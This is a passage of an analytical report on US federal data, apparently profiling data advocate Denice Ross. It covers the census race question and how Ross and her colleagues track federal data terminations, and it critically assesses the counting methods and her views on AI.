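| All federal forms follow the new standard | 28 March 2029 | 28 September 2029 | 28 September 2029 |

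In December 2025 an administration official signalled that OMB might withdraw the new categories altogether, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2025). The more serious setback came in May 2026, when the Census Bureau announced that it would keep the 1997 version of the question in the 2027 American Community Survey. It had promised the new version for that survey in *Implementation of SPD 15 in the American Community Survey* (2024). The bureau cited the latest extension, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). This explanation is weak, because that extension, in March, moved only the date for action plans, and the bureau told Talking Points Memo in April that it was still going ahead.

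In October 2026, Ross said in Federal News Network's *The systems used to measure how well research investments are working* that implementation was slowing and that race and ethnicity were also "getting pulled from surveys". Her employer, the Federation of American Scientists, had made the same point a month earlier in *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data*. The paper lists agencies' reasons for removing the questions, including legal interpretations, paperwork burden and new policy priorities.

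Researchers have warned that the 2024 standard's combined question may blur race and ethnicity and make Black Latinos harder to identify in the data. Conservative groups have raised political objections. Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's policy agenda, reported fears that the new data could be "skewed to bolster progressive political agendas". The Center for Renewing America, founded by OMB's current director, Russell Vought, argued in May 2026 that officials cannot set racial targets or defend racially drawn voting districts without an official scheme that first sorts people by race. It also argued that finer categories will lead to more grievances and programmes.

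Ross's defence of the statistical process addresses the charge of skewed data, but not the position of the Center for Renewing America, which would object to the categories even if the figures were perfect. The uses of the data offer a better reply. Meghan Maury-Fox, who served on the committee behind the new standard, told Talking Points Memo that federal figures had shown that Black and Latino people made up a smaller share of those receiving food assistance than of those eligible for it. Finer categories could help show whether language was the barrier. Lawyers also need such figures to prove discrimination. People who think government should never act on differences between racial groups will not be persuaded, but their position would also mean giving up most of the evidence on whether government treats those groups alike.

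### The 2030 census

In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the ten-year census, which has recorded race in some form since 1790. The proposal would also leave non-citizens without a green card out of the counts that decide each state's seats in Congress. The Census Bureau (2026) argues that the count should be "colorblind" and that questions about "immaterial personal characteristics" should not distort it.

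The bureau also has a practical argument. Officials expect more people to answer a shorter form, and they want to take more information from existing government records (Contreras, 2026, *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*). The American Community Survey and other surveys would still ask about race.

This objection about burden is an old one, and it has some force, because a census that fewer people answer is worse for every group. Biden's working group had recommended matching records instead of asking people again. But census answers are among the records that make matching possible, so ending the question would weaken that alternative too. The bureau has not explained how it would produce detailed counts by race without asking, or whether records would replace people's own answers. Civil rights advocates object that officials would then decide people's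 race.

The surveys cannot easily make up for the loss either. A death rate is the number of deaths divided by the population, and for a racial group the population figure is based on the census. *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap* (Grossi, 2026) summarises an argument by Paul Starr, co-editor of *The American Prospect*, that without the census question, rates of birth, death and disease would become less reliable, as would most sample surveys, which use the census to check that their samples resemble the population.

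Census figures on race depend on how the bureau asks the question and processes the answers. The number of people reporting two or more races rose from 9 million in 2010 to 33.8 million in 2020, and the bureau attributes a substantial part of the increase to changes in design, coding and processing. This is a reason to test new wording for years, as the bureau had done with the combined question, and to be careful with comparisons over time, but not a reason to dismiss the answers.

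The public comment docket had received more than 108,000 submissions by the end of October 2026, and the comment period closed on 2 November. In an outside analysis of the first 52,424 published comments, 86 per cent opposed the overall proposal, though commenters are not a representative sample of the public. The bureau must send Congress its proposed census topics by 1 April 2027. Legal challenges are likely, and a new president could still reverse the plan in 2029, a year before the count.

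## Recording federal data losses, and views on AI, since 2025

A few weeks after the November 2024 election, Ross cleared her dining-room walls for sticky notes and hosted a group of people who followed federal data closely, as she recalled in The PolicyViz Podcast's *The Future of America's Data* (2026). They reviewed what had happened to climate and environmental data in Trump's first term, then mapped out what could go wrong in his second and how they would find out. Ross left the White House in December 2024, according to Marketplace's *Federal data has been disappearing under Trump* (2025).

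### Two websites, a field guide and an institute

Ross and her colleagues now do much of their monitoring through a website, dataindex.us. Agencies announce many changes to surveys and forms in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, where few data users look. The team scrapes the notices and sends a newsletter about once a week listing those open for comment.

A second site, essentialdata.us, collects one-sentence examples of people who benefit from a particular federal dataset. Ross introduced it in June 2025 in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Data We Take for Granted*, an essay that traces her turn to advocacy to Hurricane Katrina. Rural development officers use airline passenger data to argue for new routes, but the example on the site would be the cancer patient who can now fly directly to a treatment centre. Ross tells the stories this way because, she says,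 people in a Census Bureau survey often answered that there was nothing unique about census data because you could get them from Google. The examples show that someone relies on a dataset, but not how much worse off they would be without it.

Journalists kept asking Ross which datasets were gone. Just before Halloween 2025, she and her colleagues invited "obituaries" from the public and published a list, the Federation of American Scientists' *In Remembrance of Dearly Departed Federal Datasets*. It put the number of ended datasets in the dozens. It also listed variables that agencies had deleted from continuing datasets, and online tools they had closed even though the underlying data survived. These tools included EJScreen, the Environmental Protection Agency's map of communities with heavy environmental burdens. A group outside government has rebuilt EJScreen, but the new version will become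 outdated without new federal data.

Ross told Washington Monthly's *Federal Data Are Disappearing* (2025) that she had so far seen no direct manipulation of numbers. The closest thing was a change that researchers had reported in *The Lancet*, in which agencies relabelled columns in health datasets from "gender" to "sex" without recording the change.

In May 2026 Ross published the Federal Data Field Guide with Christopher Marcum, a former senior statistician at OMB. Statisticians, geographers and research scientists misunderstand each other about what federal data are, she said in Federal News Network's *Federal data guide aims to demystify 'patchwork' of laws governing data sharing* (2026). Ross and Marcum (2026) sort the data into eight categories: statistical, administrative, geospatial, scientific, accountability, evaluation, navigation and reference. The categories matter because the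 law treats them differently. An agency must tell the public before it changes a survey, but it usually doesn't have to before it switches off a sensor.

The Federation of American Scientists opened its Data Policy Institute on 30 June 2026 with Ross as its head, and the National Academy of Public Administration elected her a fellow that November. The institute's plans include training officials in data policy, which Ross says public policy students may never encounter. In its launch announcement, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said it would be shortsighted to rebuild the federal data system as it was.

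### What counts as a termination

The institute's most detailed work so far is a tracker of federal data terminations since January 2025. Ross and her FAS colleague Chris Dick explain the method in the Federation of American Scientists' *How Do We Track Terminations of Federal Data?* (2026), from August of that year. They count three kinds of loss:

1. The documented end of a primary collection, such as a survey that no longer goes out.
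2. The end of a product derived from other data, if outsiders could not easily reproduce it or if it would not serve its purpose without the government's name on it.
3. The removal of substantive elements, such as a question on race, from a product that continues.

Each entry needs primary evidence, such as an agency notice, a press release, a regulatory filing or sometimes the absence of the data from the agency's website. The team removes duplicates, so 50 state pages of one product count once, and it leaves out web pages that only describe data. It tracks datasets that agencies took down and later restored, but doesn't include them in the total.

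The second rule needs the most judgement. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) stopped updating its list of weather disasters that cost at least $1 billion. Climate Central, a nonprofit, hired the researcher behind the list and continued it using the same method. Ross and Dick still count the list as a loss, because they think the figures may carry less weight without the government's name. Yet Ross had said on The PolicyViz Podcast that Climate Central might be a better home for them. The case for counting the annual survey of federal employees' views as a loss is stronger. When the government cancelled it for 2025, another nonprofit ran a shorter version but did not have every employee's e-mail address.

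### Why the count is 28 and not 3,000

By July 2026 the team had found 28 ended products. News reports often give a figure of 3,000 datasets, which generally comes from the counter on data.gov, the government's data catalogue. The counter fell by about that many entries in the administration's first weeks, but it also changes a lot as agencies reorganise their websites. In early spring 2025, Harvard's Library Innovation Lab saw it rise by 6,000 in one month and fall by 2,000 in the next. One entry can also be a single file, so the catalogue could list one year of the American Community Survey as hundreds of datasets. Ross and Dick, by contrast, count 350 discontinued producer price series as one product.

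Marcum, Ross's co-author on the Field Guide, also gives a high figure, estimating that agencies have removed 3,000 to 4,000 datasets from public access, according to the Data Rescue Project's *Understanding Federal Data Loss and Future Directions*. Volunteers have saved copies of some, and the status of others is unknown. His estimate concerns whether researchers can still get existing files online, while Ross and Dick want to know whether there will be new files next year.

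| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 3,000 | Fall in data.gov entries in early 2025 | Ross and Dick |
| 3,000–4,000 | Datasets removed from public access | Marcum, in Data Rescue Project |
| 28 | Whole products ended, by July 2026 | Ross and Dick |
| 38 | Whole products ended, by October 2026 | dataindex.us |
| 375 | The same 38, plus 337 removals of elements from continuing products | dataindex.us |

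The last two rows come from dataindex.us' *Federal Data Terminations Tracker*, as updated on 5 October 2026. The rise from 28 to 38 may partly reflect older losses that the team found late. The headline number is also low because the tracker counts the third kind of loss separately, although it is a termination under Ross and Dick's own definition. A total quoted from the tracker is therefore unclear unless it is identified as the headline number or one that includes the third kind.

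Newsjunkie's *Disaggregating federal dataset terminations from data-element removals* (2026) analysed all of the tracker's 375 entries, partly with a language model. Of the 337 removals, 249 were questions or categories on gender. Ten of the 38 ended products were about education. Among these products were 21 recurring series with a known start date, 13 of which had run for at least 20 years. The analysis also classed two of the 38 as proposals not yet final. If that is right, they do not meet the tracker's requirement of a documented ending.

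### Hunger and mink

The clearest case is the Food Security Supplement, a set of questions on hunger that the Department of Agriculture and the Census Bureau added to a national household survey for about 30 years. Ross says it was the only source with a full picture of hunger in each state and of hunger among children as opposed to adults. The department ended it in autumn 2025, calling it "redundant" in a press release. It belongs in the count whether or not it was redundant, because the first rule requires only that a primary collection stopped and the agency said so publicly.

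The Mink Survey was an annual count of mink pelts and the farms that produced them. The Department of Agriculture's statistics service ended it in August 2025, saying it was no longer necessary, and the industry had been shrinking for years. Ross and Dick still counted this as a loss above what they call the baseline, the ordinary retirement of old statistics under every administration, because people and animals had passed COVID-19 to each other on mink farms.

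Their argument is thin. A count of pelts could help health officials judge the industry's size and number of farms, but not whether any animals were ill. Almost any dataset might also be useful in an emergency, so by that standard very few terminations would count as ordinary. The American Statistical Association looks at the process instead. In *Assessing and Monitoring the Health of Federal Statistics*, it expects agencies to end some programmes and is most concerned about major ones being ended abruptly without considered review. That test is easier to apply consistently, and the Mink Survey was hardly a major programme.

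### The Bureau of Economic Analysis

Ross and Dick seem to contradict themselves about the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates GDP. They say they count all its discontinued tables and reports as a single product, giving GDP for metropolitan areas as an example. Later, they say that the end of the metropolitan figures was not above the baseline and that the tracker leaves it out.

Both statements can be true if the single entry covers BEA's other discontinued tables. BEA lists these in *Discontinued or Delayed Statistics* and attributes the cuts to budget or resource constraints, but it gave quite different reasons for ending the metropolitan figures. On this reading, though, Ross and Dick chose the wrong example. Many of the listed tables also ended in 2024, before Trump returned to office. BEA's *Discontinued Data Tables* (2024) gives 25 July 2024 as the end date for one large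 batch, so a tracker that starts in January 2025 should leave those out too. The confusion affects the total by at most one, because BEA has only one entry.

BEA dropped the metropolitan figures partly for privacy reasons. Suppose a metropolitan area has three counties, and BEA must hide the figure for one of them because it would reveal the business of a single large company. If BEA publishes the total and the other two figures, anyone can find the hidden one by subtraction, so it has to hide a second county. Without the total, it can publish two counties instead of one. BEA also explains that OMB redefines metropolitan areas every year without accounting for older county boundaries, which makes long-term comparisons unreliable.

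BEA still publishes the county figures and offers a tool for adding them up, but in its technical document it describes the results as "of lesser quality than the official statistics" (BEA, 2026). The decision looks reasonable, but cities have lost something by it.

In February 2026, BEA also stopped publishing its statistics on the arts economy. Córdova (2026) points out in *Why Did the US Stop Tracking Its Trillion-Dollar Creative Economy?* that the sector accounts for more than 4 per cent of the country's economic activity. If Ross and Dick treat these statistics like BEA's other reports, the loss adds nothing to their total, which is a count of products and shows little about how much each one mattered.

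### Why agencies end collections

The reasons on record vary widely, and some agencies gave none:

| Collection or product | What happened | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Food Security Supplement | Ended by press release | "Redundant" |
| Mink Survey | Ended by notice | No longer necessary |
| Metropolitan GDP and income (not counted) | Ended by notice | Privacy and quality |
| Demographic and Health Surveys in more than 90 countries | US funding ended | Closure of the aid agency USAID |
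| Violence Against Children and Youth Survey | Stopped after its pilot | No notice; the team had lost their jobs |
| Monthly tables of immigration arrests and deportations | None after 16 January 2025 | No notice |

Some federal data losses are hard to date. The Energy Information Administration last published its report on petroleum storage capacity in May 2024. It promised the next edition for May 2025, then June 2025, then summer 2026, and in February 2026 it marked the report "Discontinued" on its page.

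Ross sees three patterns in the federal data losses. Agencies removed data that did not fit the administration's priorities, mainly on gender, diversity and climate. They also lost staff, contracts and advisory committees, so the remaining data may arrive late or with less detail. The third pattern, which she dates from summer 2025, is an attack on data that might show policies failing. She told Washington Monthly that the Social Security Administration's figures on call-centre waiting times disappeared around the time it was letting thousands of employees go.

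The first pattern is well documented, since most of the removed elements concern gender and follow from one of Trump's executive orders. Ross's evidence for the third is timing. An agency that has just lost thousands of people might stop publishing figures to avoid embarrassment, or because nobody is left to compile them. The second pattern is mostly missing from the tracker, because a late or less accurate dataset has not ended. Yet according to *Meet the former U.S. data chief taking the 'Lorax' approach* (Alder, 2026), Ross thinks this loss of capacity may be the hardest to recover from.

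### Can public comment save a dataset?

The Paperwork Reduction Act requires an agency that wants to make a substantive change to a survey or form to publish a notice in the Federal Register and invite comments. OMB then decides whether to approve the change. Ross wants data users to submit comments. She told Data-Smart City Solutions that without them, agency staff may assume that a change is fine or that nobody cares about the dataset. Comments give staff who want to keep a question some evidence that people need it, although the agency does not have to follow the comments.

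The rule's main weakness is that it covers changes to a data collection but not its termination, unless the collection is tied to a regulation. An agency may have to consult the public before deleting one question from a survey, but not before ending the whole survey. Data from satellites and sensors typically have no such protection. Marcum concluded that most of the cuts were probably legal under the act.

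The Food Security Supplement was a late test of the method. In October 2025, after the department had announced the end of the survey, dataindex.us (2025) held a briefing and asked its followers to "submit a comment to save the data". The survey was still among the terminated products in July 2026. When Ross explained the approach on The PolicyViz Podcast, she named no dataset that comments had saved. The success that Alder reports from her is that hundreds of people have attended webinars about Federal Register notices. Those people may have influenced an agency, but attendance doesn't show that they did.

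A court order had a more visible effect, leading the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to put its Social Vulnerability Index back online, but the agency no longer updates it. Legislation can do more because it can require an agency to keep collecting data. Congress has required this for the national school tests known as the Nation's Report Card, and the law specifies which details about pupils the government must collect. Most data are not covered by such a law, and the institute has observed agencies cutting back to what statutes require.

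### Views on AI

Ross has said little about AI. She has mentioned that ocean data from NOAA's drifting buoys help train software that finds safe shipping routes, and that the government will need good data to see how AI is changing work. She said more in the 2026 interview with Data-Smart City Solutions, when Stephen Goldsmith asked how a city should make its data accessible now that AI lets more people use them.

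Part of her answer was about fitness for purpose, meaning whether data are accurate enough for a particular use, given what is at stake. States collect Social Security numbers from people who apply for food aid, and Ross says they use them only as a rough form of identification. If the federal government uses them to detect fraud, people could lose their benefits because of a typing error. If 1 per cent of a million numbers were wrong, an agency that treated every mismatch as suspected fraud would suspect 10,000 innocent people. The same errors matter much less to a clerk who also has the applicant's name and address, just as Ross's abandoned permit applications in New Orleans caused no harm until someone tried to count them.

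The principle is sound, but the example depends on how many of the numbers are wrong, and Ross gave no error rate. Her claim that states never use them rigorously is also sweeping. The danger isn't specific to AI, because simply comparing two lists could do the same damage.

She also wanted the public to take part in building AI tools, and gave Flint, Michigan, as an example. After the city's water crisis, officials had no reliable record of which houses had lead pipes. A group of technologists built a machine-learning model to predict where the pipes were, and by Ross's account 70 per cent of the digs that followed its predictions found lead. The city then changed contractors and spread the digging equally across neighbourhoods, and the rate fell to 15 per cent. Ross says that poorer Black neighbourhoods continued to be poisoned while crews reassured richer, whiter ones that their water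 was clean.

She gave no source for the two percentages, and the change of method may not explain the whole drop. If crews had already dug at the most likely addresses, the rate would have fallen somewhat even with the model.

Ross blames the model's abandonment on the technologists' failure to involve residents. She argues that public support would have made it politically impossible to abandon. She may be right, but she also imagines a council member looking at the map and asking why nobody was digging in their neighbourhood. That kind of public pressure favours spreading the digs equally. More participation would have protected the model only if residents of the worst-affected areas had a strong voice, or if the others accepted that they should wait.

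Ross's team also mistakenly reported in the October 2025 list of lost datasets that the "System Name" column had vanished from the government's inventory of its own AI uses. The government had only restructured the file, and the column was still there. The Federation of American Scientists published a correction and took the item off the list. The team now reviews every reported loss line by line before adding it to the tracker.
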